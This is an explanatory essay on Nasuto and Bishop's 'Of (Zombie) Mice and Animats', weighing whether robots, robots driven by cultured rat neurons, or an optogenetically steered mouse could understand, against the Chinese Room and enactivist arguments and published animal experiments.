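# Nasuto and Bishop's "Of (Zombie) Mice and Animats": can robots, cultured neurons or a remotely driven mouse understand?

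## What does the chapter claim, and what was it answering?

*Of (zombie) mice and animats* (2013) is a book chapter by Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop on whether a computer program could come to understand anything if engineers gave it a body. They consider an ordinary robot, a robot with living neurons in its control loop, and a whole living mouse, and argue that the answer is no in each case. Their argument builds on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980.

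Nasuto and Bishop had both worked on the subject before. Nasuto, at the University of Reading, had helped build a small wheeled robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, which the chapter discusses. Bishop, at Goldsmiths, University of London, had edited a 2002 collection of essays on Searle's argument, *Views into the Chinese Room*, with John Preston. The chapter came out of PT-AI, a conference that the philosopher Vincent Müller organised in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. Its programme listed Rolf Pfeifer and Kevin O'Regan as speakers, whose work had shaped much of the robotics that Nasuto and Bishop criticise. After two rounds of review, Müller (2012) collected the papers in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. The book went on sale in September 2012 with a 2013 copyright date, so the chapter is usually dated 2013.

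Nasuto and Bishop later expanded the material with two colleagues at Reading, Etienne Roesch and Matthew Spencer. *Zombie Mouse in a Chinese Room* appeared in *Philosophy & Technology*, online in February 2014 and in print in June 2015. It states the argument's assumptions more explicitly than the chapter does, and it answers an objection that the chapter does not address.

### Computationalism and the Chinese Room

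The chapter argues against computationalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right computation, whatever the hardware. In *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, Bishop (2009) defines the view more exactly. A cognitive state, such as a belief, is a computational relation to a representation that has content, and a change from one such state to another is a computational operation on those representations. Bishop traces the view to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who noticed in the 1960s that the same psychological state, such as pain, can occur in organisms with very different bodies, just as the same abstract computing machine can run on many kinds of hardware. Putnam explained this by proposing that psychological states are states of such a machine. If he was right, a silicon computer running the right program would have the same psychological states as an organism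 with neurons.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the boldest form of this idea, which he named "strong AI". This is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but the program, when asked, could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he did not. Supporters of strong AI counted such answers as understanding.

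Searle's test was to imagine doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he returns answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. He answers questions about English stories just as well, and he does understand those. Searle concludes that a computer running the Chinese program doesn't understand Chinese either, because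 it has nothing that he lacks.

Nasuto and Bishop use a looser version, in which the people outside converse with the room and need not stick to one story. For a long time no program could do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Robert Damper, who in 2001 dismissed the scenario as near science fiction for that reason. Large language models have since made fluent conversation with a machine ordinary. This alone does not count against Searle, because he granted from the start that a program could be fluent.

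Searle later set the reasoning out in premises, and Bishop gives it much the same form:

- Programs are purely formal. They specify operations on symbols by shape alone (syntax).
- Minds have contents. Their states mean something (semantics).
- Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
- Therefore running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The thought experiment is meant to support the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics. The man in the room has all the syntax he needs, but he doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. Searle also puts the point in terms of intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something, as a thought can be about hamburgers. The man sees the Chinese word for hamburger only as a squiggle, so for him it isn't about hamburgers.

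Several critics deny that a running program is purely formal. The program's text may be, but a computer executing it is a physical system in which one event causes another. David Chalmers, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Margaret Boden similarly argues that the effects of a running program give it a "toehold in semantics". Searle could reply from his 1980 paper that any physical effects a particular machine adds belong to that machine, since the same program could run on water pipes and the computationalist has already said that the hardware is irrelevant.

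Nasuto and colleagues also answer Boden by arguing that a processor merely behaves in accordance with physical law, and no more understands its instructions than a stream understands its way downhill. This seems too quick, because Boden suggested that some causal processes carry meaning, and the comparison with a stream assumes that this one does not. They concede that if the rule-book let Searle use Google Translate and keep notes in English, he would gradually learn Chinese, as anyone might with a good dictionary. So they stipulate that the rule-book may contain only operations on uninterpreted symbols, however complex.

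Searle accepts that machines can think, but he denies that anything could understand solely because it runs a program. "We are precisely such machines," he writes of human beings, and he adds that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. He allows that a quite different chemistry might also work, and treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Understanding, on his view, depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. This leaves open a possibility that Nasuto and Bishop take seriously, that a program could acquire those powers if it were combined with biological material.

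### The systems reply and Haugeland's Hao

Many readers of Searle accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese but argue that the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rule-book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. On this view, known as the systems reply, the man is only one component, rather like the processor in a computer. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rule-book, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. Nothing in the system now lies outside the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle infers that the system doesn't either.

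A defender of the reply could still say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle answers that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

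John Haugeland, to whose memory Müller dedicated the conference and the book, took the retreat further in the 2002 collection. He named the second subsystem Hao and compared the case to a patient with multiple personalities. Hao reads and writes Chinese, knows no English, and is otherwise deaf, dumb, blind and paralysed. Haugeland saw no reason to draw conclusions about Hao from Searle's ignorance of Chinese. He argued that Searle's inference relies on an ambiguity in the word "in". Hao may be in Searle in the sense that Searle carries out the steps, but it does not follow that Searle would understand whatever Hao understands.

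David Cole illustrates the point with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. If someone asks the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast, or what it thinks of Mao, the answers will not report Searle's breakfast or politics, because they come from the program and its database. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such understanding could exist apart from the man's own consciousness, but this is a weaker objection than the contradiction Searle seemed to have found.

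Nasuto and colleagues reply that Searle may well laugh at a joke told in English because he finds it funny. If the joke is told in Chinese, the memorised rules may lead him to write the Chinese for laughter, but he will not get the joke or feel amused. They add that a small child may laugh along at adult jokes without understanding them. They conclude that observers cannot distinguish Searle running Hao from Searle speaking English by behaviour alone, but that the two still differ in conscious experience. Following the philosopher Galen Strawson, they hold that this difference is central to what it means to understand.

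I do not think an advocate of Hao need accept this, and the reason is simple.

Hao's amusement, if there is any, would belong to Hao, just as his knowledge of Chinese would, so Haugeland would expect Searle to feel nothing. The comparison with the child does not help much either, since the child could not answer questions about the joke and Hao, by hypothesis, can answer all of them. To rule out an amused Hao, Nasuto and colleagues would need a separate reason to believe that running the program produces no experience. At this point they only describe Hao as ungrounded symbol manipulation, which repeats Searle's argument.

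The reply also brings in phenomenal experience, which is what it feels like to be in a state such as pain or seeing red. This differs from understanding, which is grasping what something means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could hold that a program might create understanding without consciousness, or that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language. Searle ties the two together. By 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as an argument about "consciousness or intentionality", a shift that has no direct support in the 1980 argument, according to the encyclopedia. The 2013 chapter is almost entirely about understanding and intentionality, and it does not use Bishop's separate argument about experience, "dancing with pixies".

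### The robot reply

Other critics accept Searle's conclusion about the room but argue that a better-equipped machine could understand. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, handled or eaten one, and a computer in a closed room has done none of this. These critics propose putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can move about and act on things. Its symbols would then be connected to the world, and according to this robot reply, those connections would give them meaning.

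Searle first observes that this concedes that cognition is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know either of these things. He has a longer rule-book and more symbols to match. He sees nothing through the camera and does not intend any movement of the limbs. Nasuto and Bishop agree with him and add that anyone who credits such a robot with genuine mental states must do the same for a modern car, which also has sensors and a computer.

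Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of computationalism, thought that Searle's answer to the robot reply proved too little. He argued that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head may well be the wrong sort of link between symbols and things, but that it doesn't follow that every link would be wrong. His objection draws on a family of theories on which a state gets its content from its causal connections to what it represents, whether or not anyone inside the system knows about those connections. On these theories, the man's ignorance is irrelevant. Searle rejects them and still thinks of meaning as something available to a conscious subject. Much of the disagreement over the robot reply stems from this dispute about meaning, which Nasuto and Bishop do not try to settle in general.

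One more reply to Searle matters for what Nasuto and Bishop do next. It supposes that the program simulates, neuron by neuron, the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Searle responds by imagining the man working a huge system of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse, and says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's causal powers. This response doesn't cover a culture of real neurons, which is not a simulation and may have whatever causal powers living cells have.

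### What Nasuto and Bishop add

Nasuto and Bishop defend two theses. The first is that a robot body does not help a program understand if it contributes only sensing and movement. They direct this at cognitive robotics, whose practitioners hope to explain cognition by building machines that act in the world, and at the parts of enactivism (a family of theories on which cognition arises from an organism's activity in its world) that those practitioners have borrowed. The second is that hybrids of computer and living tissue also fail to understand, unless their designers take the living body seriously. The test cases are the animat, a robot controlled through a culture of living neurons, and the "zombie mouse", a living mouse whose behaviour comes from outside stimulation of its brain.

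Neither thesis comes with a new defence of the Chinese Room Argument (CRA). Nasuto and Bishop say that Searle's argument has so far withstood every attempt at a decisive rebuttal, and they start from there. Nasuto and colleagues are blunter in 2015, writing that their article "is not an attempt to buttress the CRA". They claim that if the argument holds, it holds against cognitive robots and against bio-machine hybrids as engineers currently build them.

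So a reader who thinks that Haugeland was right about Hao, or Fodor about causal links, can accept that conditional claim and still have no reason to deny understanding to a robot or an animat. The failure of Searle's argument would leave open whether either one understands. The conditional claim also needs its own argument. Searle can take the computer's place in the room because all the computer contributes to running the program is rule-following, but he cannot take the place of living neurons on the same terms, since by his own account they may contribute a good deal more.

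## Why would a robot body not give a program understanding?

Searle answered the robot reply by imagining himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reached him as more Chinese symbols. By 2011 many roboticists thought this answer overlooked why a body matters. They no longer treated the body as a set of attachments to a computer, and they looked to enactivism to explain why acting in the world might matter to the mind. Nasuto and Bishop respond that these roboticists adopted one strand of enactivism and left out the one that might have helped them.

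### Two strands of enactivism

Roboticists mostly favour the sensorimotor account, which the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë set out in 2001 and which Noë developed in his 2004 book *Action in Perception*. It treats seeing as something a perceiver does. A cup looks larger as you step towards it, and its outline changes as you walk round it. Seeing the cup means having a practical grasp of such regularities and using that grasp to explore. O'Regan and Noë also hold that the quality of an experience lies in these regularities. The account does not obviously require the perceiver to be alive. A machine with a camera and wheels also receives input that changes in regular ways as it moves, and engineers can program it to learn these regularities.

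The other strand comes from the biologist Francisco Varela, who wrote *The Embodied Mind* with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch in 1991. It starts from organisational closure, which Varela defined in 1979. In a closed system, the processes form a network in which each depends on the others to produce it, and together they make up a unit distinct from its surroundings. A living cell is closed in this sense. Pumps in its membrane keep the chemicals inside at the concentrations its reactions need, and those reactions produce the membrane.

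The cell is also the standard example of autopoiesis, the continuous self-production of a living system. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars rather than itself. Nasuto and Bishop stress that closure is broader than autopoiesis, since it also applies to nervous systems and even societies. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, complain that the two strands have become hard to tell apart. Noë called the sensorimotor account "enactive", and many researchers now associate the word with that account alone. Froese and Ziemke think the account lacks a biology of agency.

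As an example of the roboticists' preference, Nasuto and Bishop quote two philosophers at the University of the Basque Country, Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno. In 2006 the pair wrote that the idea that cognition is a matter of self-construction was awkward for robotics and "conceptually uncomfortable". Nasuto and Bishop suspect them of expediency, or of confusing closure with autopoiesis.

This is unfair. Nasuto and Bishop add a bracketed gloss to the quotation, saying that the uncomfortable thesis is that autopoiesis is necessary for cognition. But in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, Barandiaran and Moreno discuss the thesis that self-construction is "not only necessary but sufficient". Their remark about robotics does count against necessity, because only a necessary condition would exclude machines that don't build themselves. But most of what they say is directed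 at sufficiency. An animal can fail at a cognitive task while its metabolism carries on normally, and they think the opposite of cognitive success is something like coma or madness, not death. They imagine a dog that barks at its owner when he comes home from work smelling different. The barking meets no metabolic need that they can identify, and they suggest that it responds to a breakdown in the dog's habitual way of recognising him.

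Barandiaran and Moreno also keep the idea of closure. They propose that a nervous system can develop a second self-sustaining organisation, in which patterns of neural activity produce behaviour that in turn keeps those patterns stable. The body matters a good deal here, because the neural systems that regulate the internal organs influence which patterns survive early in development. In a later paper, *Adaptivity*, they even look to a minimal metabolism for the origin of purpose. They disagree with Nasuto and Bishop mainly over whether the organisation that makes something cognitive has to be metabolic. They find neurons especially revealing only because neurons make a new kind of organisation possible, which seems to leave room for a machine that achieves it by other means.

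### "Are you hungry?"

To show what the sensorimotor account leaves out, Nasuto and Bishop imagine someone outside the Chinese Room asking Searle, in Chinese, whether he is hungry. They think this differs in kind from a question about hamburgers or restaurants. Searle can talk about the outside world without understanding a word, because the rule-book can record which symbols occur together and how often. Nasuto and Bishop call this "merely a statistical problem", which computers can already solve. But these records concern external things, so they won't help Searle express a state of his own body. If cruel interrogators locked the door and waited, he would die because he couldn't ask for food in Chinese. Nasuto and Bishop find it ironic that he could meanwhile discuss the interrogators' hunger, which is an external fact to him.

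This is mistaken if it is a claim about what the room could say. Searle stipulated that the room's answers would match a native speaker's, and a native speaker can easily answer "Are you hungry?". The rules could supply a convincing reply, perhaps one that varied with the time of day. Nasuto and Bishop must therefore mean that the reply would not express anybody's hunger, so it matters whose hunger they have in mind.

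Suppose the body in question is Searle's. He is playing the part of the computer's processor, so the room's answers don't need to report his hunger or anything else about him. They could easily be made to, though. A sensor could print a certain Chinese symbol when his blood sugar falls, and an added rule could tell him which symbols to pass out in response. The people outside would read a request for food and send in a meal, but Searle still wouldn't know what the symbol meant. He was starving only because nobody had connected his body to the rule-book, and connecting it leaves his original argument unchanged.

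Suppose instead that the hunger is the system's. A room has no body to feed, so the right answer may be no. But a robot has internal conditions. It can measure its battery charge and motor temperature, and head for a charging point when the charge runs low. Its rule-book then includes rules about the system itself, whereas Nasuto and Bishop assume that the associations in the rule-book "relate only to external objects".

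Some roboticists concede that existing machines sense too little and propose adding more sensors, for example for touch or the position of the limbs. Nasuto and Bishop answer that this would only produce "larger rule-books, vectors to correlate or look-up tables". Their answer is fair if one accepts Searle's argument, since a symbol from a battery gauge is as meaningless to the man in the robot as one from a camera. But it also removes the contrast between outer and inner states that the hunger example relied on. Nasuto and Bishop need to distinguish a low battery from an empty stomach, and they do so by saying that computational systems have no physiological states.

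Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot, described by Domenico Parisi, with two inputs meant to encode its hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke say that explaining its behaviour by a desire to drink is at best a metaphor, because only an observer gives the inputs that meaning. They make the same objection to "value systems", which engineers add to robots so that a signal marks some outcomes as better than others. In their view, such a signal complicates the link between the sensors and the motors but doesn't make anything matter to the robot.

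### A dilemma for the sensorimotor account

Nasuto and Bishop also argue that roboticists who adopt the sensorimotor account seem to think of bodies much as computationalists think of hardware, so that any body will do if it produces the same patterns of sensation and movement. If so, a body can give the nervous system only correlations between motor and sensory activity. But the senses also correlate with one another, as when someone sees a plate hit the floor and hears it break. Both kinds of correlation involve certain groups of neurons becoming active together. Nasuto and Bishop see nothing in the account to explain why pairing movement with sensation should yield a deeper understanding than pairing one sensation with another.

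Nasuto and Bishop point to the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported in 1998. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the person reports feeling that the rubber hand is their own. The correlation between sight and touch produces the illusion without the person moving.

The alternative is to say that the body's makeup matters after all, or that sensorimotor laws involve more than association. Nasuto and Bishop argue that either answer brings biology into the explanation, because the extra factor must come from the organism's physical and chemical properties, including the metabolism of its cells.

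An advocate of the sensorimotor account could dispute both points. Movement differs from a second sense because the perceiver controls it. By turning your head, you can find out which changes depend on your own movement and which would have happened anyway, which is hard to learn by watching passively. Noë similarly says that only self-movement allows a perceiver to test the relevant patterns. Nasuto and Bishop could answer that control, too, reaches the brain only as patterns of neural activity, but this assumes that everything relevant to perception happens in the brain, which enactivists generally reject. The rubber hand illusion also gives their argument little support, since the people who experience it have spent their lives moving their own hands.

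The "something more" also need not be "something biological". It might be control itself, or the perceiver's use of what it has learned, and an engineer could try to build either into a machine. Froese and Ziemke argue more carefully for biology. They observe that exercising a skill differs from merely undergoing an interaction, because it takes an agent who intends something. The sensorimotor account therefore presupposes an agent, but a loop connecting sensors and motors does not explain how an agent arises. A thermostat has such a loop, but few people would say that it intends to keep the house warm.

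### Whose goals does a robot have?

Nasuto and Bishop argue that formal rules do not compel a machine to follow them or to do anything else. A robot acts because its designers arranged for it to act, and its autonomy is only "as-if", a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. But organisms have drives at every level, from the chemistry of a single cell to a whole animal's need for food. An animal's response to information consists of biological changes that affect its survival, and Nasuto and Bishop conclude that such changes have meaning for the animal itself.

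Nasuto and colleagues later restated this in terms of constraints. In any computation, they say, a physical system passes through a series of states, and constraints determine which series it follows. Programmers impose the constraints from outside and use them to interpret the result. A cognitive agent would have to set its own constraints, which they say no existing form of computing comes close to doing.

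Boden's objection to Searle can be raised again against the point about formal rules, since a running program, unlike a list of rules, makes things happen. The appeal to designers is not decisive either. Animals did not choose their hunger, which evolution gave them, so a goal can't belong to somebody else just because it came from outside.

Barandiaran and Moreno avoid this difficulty by setting origins aside. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, they argue that neither a designer's intention nor a history of natural selection is enough to give a system a purpose. People might select cars for their colour, but that does not give a red car the purpose of pleasing its owner. For Barandiaran and Moreno, purpose depends on the role the goal plays in the system's present organisation. A thermostat may keep a house at 23°C, but it would exist just as well in a cold house, whereas a cell that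 fails to keep its chemistry within certain limits ceases to exist. They therefore regard self-maintenance as the cell's own goal.

Jonas compared organisms with a target-seeking torpedo. Such a machine exists whether it is running or idle, whereas an organism must keep going to exist, and so, he thought, the organism has a concern in existing. Froese and Ziemke build on this. They accept that a system needs a loop of sensing and acting to have a meaningful perspective on the world, but deny that this is enough. The system must also produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual, which they call constitutive autonomy, and regulate itself in response to threats to its continued existence, which they call adaptivity.

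This comes close to what Nasuto and Bishop want, and they cite the paper as a forerunner, but Froese and Ziemke are more cautious about metabolism. They admit in a footnote that their claim about it does not follow logically, and they ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the resulting theory. They also leave open whether something other than metabolism could put a system's existence at stake in the same way. Nasuto and Bishop go further, saying that no computational system can be jointly grounded in the outside world and in internal states, mainly because such systems lack physiological states. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, since their opponents want to know why the internal states have to be physiological.

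### Could a machine meet the requirement?

O'Regan would reject this requirement. Nasuto and Bishop cite his 2010 talk, "How to make a robot that feels". His standard example is the softness of a sponge, which he takes to be the way the sponge gives when someone presses it. If that is right, a robot that could press the sponge, register how it gives and use this to guide what it did next would already have much of what it needs to feel softness, whatever its cells or circuits were like. Nasuto and Bishop acknowledge in a footnote that they are criticising the early joint work of O'Regan and Noë, as roboticists adopted it, and that the two men have since moved in different directions. They cite a later book by Noë in support of their own position.

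Other critics accept that closure matters and look for it in machines. *Conscious Enactive Computation* (Estrada, 2018) discusses Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst's proposal that a thermostat and the house it heats form a closed loop, since each affects the other. They find the same kind of loop in a Turing machine, the abstract device that defines digital computation, because its head changes the tape and the tape determines what the head does next. Estrada replies that this is not enough, because a thermostat and a house regulate temperature together but don't build each other, and their loop exists at only one level of organisation.

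Estrada then tries to get a second level from the machine's program, which often takes the machine through a series of states and back to an earlier one. But many things follow a closed path of this kind. Estrada's own example is water that is frozen and then thaws, and nobody would say the water has drives. A machine that returns to an earlier state has not produced any of its own parts, so this kind of closure lacks the feature that made it plausible that the cell has goals.

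A robot that regulates its own internal condition is a more serious candidate. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who broadly favours the biological view, allows that physical robots could have real needs for energy and structural integrity. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* describes the resulting self-regulation as genuine but non-biological homeostasis, which would still fall short of autopoiesis. Present robots also risk little by failing. A robot with a flat battery stays intact until somebody charges it, whereas a starved animal cannot be revived. Engineers could build a robot whose controller decayed permanently without power, so that it had to act to go on existing, but it still wouldn't make its own parts. Nasuto and Bishop don't say whether an organism's states have meaning because it can die or because it produces itself, and this robot would meet only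 the first condition.

The enactivist claim that organisms have purposes is also disputed. *Living systems*, a paper that compares enactivism with the original theory of autopoiesis, grants that an organism and its environment affect each other in a distinctive way, but denies that these dynamics justify talk of goals. If that is right, Nasuto and Bishop have not yet shown that even a cell's states mean anything to the cell.

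Seth argues more fully for the importance of life, though his subject is consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body and mainly serve to keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going. Individual cells must also keep themselves alive. Some neurons, for instance, appear to fire partly to prevent harmful by-products of metabolism from building up, which makes it hard to separate what a neuron does from what it is made of.

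Seth's argument in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* at least gives a reason why metabolism might matter, and Nasuto and Bishop offer little of that kind. But Seth says he knows of no conclusive argument for his position and describes it as a minority view. His argument is also hard to extend to understanding, because he separates consciousness from intelligence and accepts that computation can produce at least some forms of intelligence. He mentions only in passing that genuine understanding might need a body, and treats this possibility as separate from his argument about consciousness. Nasuto and Bishop mention "raw feel" and understanding together, as though whatever explained one would explain the other.

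Even if metabolism is necessary for understanding, it is not enough. Searle has a metabolism and a full set of drives, yet in the Chinese room he understands no Chinese. Nasuto and Bishop's explanation is that he deals with the world only through the rule-book. If he could deal with it directly, he would soon connect the new symbols with things that already mean something to him, as any language learner does. On their account, a living body helps only if its needs and experiences are connected in the right way to the symbols it handles.

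## Why would living neurons, or a living mouse, not be enough?

A person with a cochlear implant is a hybrid of living tissue and machine in which the person, not the implant, understands speech. Nasuto and Bishop therefore sort hybrids by "who is in charge", and set aside prostheses and implants because a sentient being controls them. They want a hybrid in which a formal system is in charge and the living part supplies whatever an ordinary robot lacks. Their first candidate is the animat that Nasuto helped build at Reading.

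### The Reading animat

The Reading team took cortical tissue from rat foetuses, broke up its structure and seeded the loose neurons on a plate with nutrients. An 8 by 8 grid of electrodes in the base could record from the cells and stimulate them. Within a day the neurons tended to form a single, densely connected layer, and within a week they were firing spontaneously. Over the next few weeks the firing grew into bursts across the whole culture, which matured at about a month. These cultures contained tens of thousands of neurons.

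The team linked the culture to a small commercial robot on wheels. Readings from the robot's ultrasonic sensors were converted into electrical pulses to the neurons. One computer used machine learning to pick out features of the neurons' activity, and another turned these into commands for the wheels. The robot's movement then changed the sensor readings, and so changed the pulses the neurons received. The robot could avoid obstacles in a simple way, much like a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple robot whose sensors drive its motors more or less directly.

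Nasuto and Bishop think such tissue could do much more. The cultures had working synapses that responded to acetylcholine, a chemical that many neuroscientists link to attention, learning and working memory. Their connections also developed from a random arrangement towards one resembling the cortex. This is weak evidence that the cultures could attend or remember, because in an intact brain acetylcholine reaches the cortex from structures beneath it, which a dish of cortical cells lacks.

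It is also unclear whether the neurons or the computers control this robot. Nasuto and Bishop class animats as driven by formal systems, yet they describe their own as controlled by living neurons. Searle could do the two computers' work by following a rule-book for turning recorded activity into wheel commands, and he would learn nothing about the robot's surroundings. But he could replace the neurons only by simulating them, so the Chinese Room Argument doesn't by itself settle whether the robot understands.

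### Training a culture

Answering questions in Chinese is much harder than avoiding walls, so Nasuto and Bishop need some reason to think that a culture could learn. They rely mainly on an experiment from Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech. In *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network* (2008), Bakkum, Chao and Potter trained a network of living cortical neurons to reach patterns of activity chosen in advance. Their algorithm stimulated the network in patterns through an electrode array and adjusted its choice of patterns according to what the animat did. The network reached the target states within tens of minutes, and the animat settled into moving in the direction the experimenters wanted.

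The same laboratory had first developed the method on simulated neurons. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), the simulated animat learned to enter a target area and stay there, but only if random background stimulation kept the network stable. Living networks add another difficulty because their connections keep changing, according to *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (2023). A stimulus that produces one response now may produce another later, so the experimenter has to track the change while training continues.

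Nasuto and Bishop conclude that this kind of training could "in principle" produce any association, including the right Chinese reply to a Chinese question. The evidence does not support so broad a claim. They also cite an older method by Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom, who stimulated a culture repeatedly and stopped once a chosen electrode recorded the desired response. When le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) repeated the procedure in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, responses improved on average, but in some experiments it did not seem to work. Nasuto and Bishop's optimism about training does not weaken their argument, because it grants their opponents more than the experiments support. They go on to argue that even an animat fluent in Chinese would not understand it.

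### A dish is not a body

Their first objection comes from *Embodiment or Envatment?*, in which Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson examine the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, where surgeons remove your brain, keep it alive in a tank of nutrients, and wire it to a supercomputer that sends it exactly the signals it used to receive from your body. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that the vat could work only if it were a substitute body. It would have to regulate itself, respond to the brain's control and be able to sense and act in the world. In their view, consciousness depends on the brain's close coupling with the processes that keep an organism alive, so neurons alone do not produce it.

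The animat falls well short of that. The dish keeps the neurons alive, but they do not regulate it, and they get the same nutrients whatever the robot does, even if it hits a wall. Nasuto and Bishop conclude that the animat has little more than a loop of sensing and movement, which they had already judged insufficient for understanding in ordinary robots.

Cosmelli and Thompson, however, were writing about consciousness. Nasuto and colleagues acknowledge this in 2015, and say only that the argument "might as well apply to intentionality". The argument also depends on how engineers build these systems. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent systems, in which tiny channels bring nutrients to the neurons and remove their waste. An engineer could let the neurons' own activity control the flow, so that a culture that performed badly received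 fewer nutrients. That would not make the dish a self-producing organism, but the neurons would then have something at stake in what the robot did.

### From steered rats to a driven mouse

To remove any doubt about the body, Nasuto and Bishop replace the robot with a living rodent. They start from *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002). According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the team fitted five rats with brain electrodes and electronic backpacks. When a rat reached a turn in a maze, the operator stimulated the part of its cortex that handles whisker signals, to mimic a touch on one side. If the rat turned that way, it received a rewarding pulse to the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway involved in pleasure.

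An operator could steer a trained rat through pipes and mazes from up to 500 metres away, according to Genome Biology (2002). Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* adds that the commands could send rats into brightly lit open spaces, which they normally avoid. But even continuous stimulation of the reward pathway would not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. Talwar said of the rats, "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts," according to innovations-report.

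Nasuto and Bishop object that Talwar's method works only because the rat wants the reward and can tell the cues apart. If an experimenter used it to teach a rat to manipulate Chinese symbols, the rat might attach its own meaning to them, and any understanding would come from the rat. Electrodes are also too coarse to produce the detailed patterns of brain activity that the task might require.

Optogenetics deals with the second problem. Researchers use a virus to give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, originally from algae or bacteria, and can then use light to switch those neurons on or off with millisecond precision. In *Excitatory transmission from the amygdala to nucleus accumbens facilitates reward seeking* (2011), Stuber, Sparta and colleagues used it on nerve fibres that run between two brain regions involved in emotion and reward. When a mouse poked its nose into one port,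 these fibres received a train of light pulses, while a second port did nothing. In a single 60-minute session, 12 mice with the light-sensitive protein readily learned to poke the first port, but 10 control mice without the protein did not.

Stuber and colleagues also did the reverse, using light to silence the fibres while a tone and a lamp signalled that sugar water was coming. These mice licked less than the controls, with seven animals in each group. The laser was on from the first training session, so the experiment mostly showed that the response failed to develop normally. Nasuto and Bishop instead describe it as stopping a response the mice had already learned. Either way, these mice were still acting on their own wants, as Talwar's rats were.

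So Nasuto and Bishop prefer an experiment that Viviana Gradinaru and colleagues, in Karl Deisseroth's group, published in 2007. A mouse was exploring freely when the experimenters shone light on its right motor cortex. It turned steadily to the left until the light went off, then immediately went back to exploring. The experimenters had not trained it or offered it anything. Control of this kind has since become finer. *Basal ganglia–spinal cord pathway that commands locomotor gait asymmetries in mice* (2024) reports that light on certain brainstem neurons also made mice turn, and that slower pulses produced wider, gentler turns.

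The zombie mouse combines these experiments. Nasuto and Bishop imagine light controlling a mouse's brain so precisely that, when Chinese characters appear, the brain goes through the sequence of states the rule-book requires and the mouse presses levers that spell out a suitable reply. No experiment has come near this. Their argument about it runs roughly as follows:

1. The zombie mouse has a living body, a whole brain and working senses, so it lacks nothing that embodiment could provide.
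2. Its Chinese behaviour comes from outside and does not serve its needs. Normally an animal's needs lead it to act, whereas here the imposed actions create needs, for instance by using up energy.
3. Behaviour has meaning for an animal only if it arises from the animal's own needs in the right way.
4. So the mouse does not understand the Chinese.
5. An animat trained in the same way has a much poorer body than the mouse.
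6. So the animat does not understand Chinese either.

### Does the mouse's failure carry over to the animat?

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which comes from enactivism rather than from Searle. A reader who accepts the Chinese Room Argument but not the enactivist account of meaning can reject that premise. The choice of Chinese also makes the fourth step look better supported than it is. An ordinary mouse that earned food for each correct lever press would not understand Chinese either, so the failure may reflect the limits of mice. A fairer test would use something mice do understand, such as finding food.

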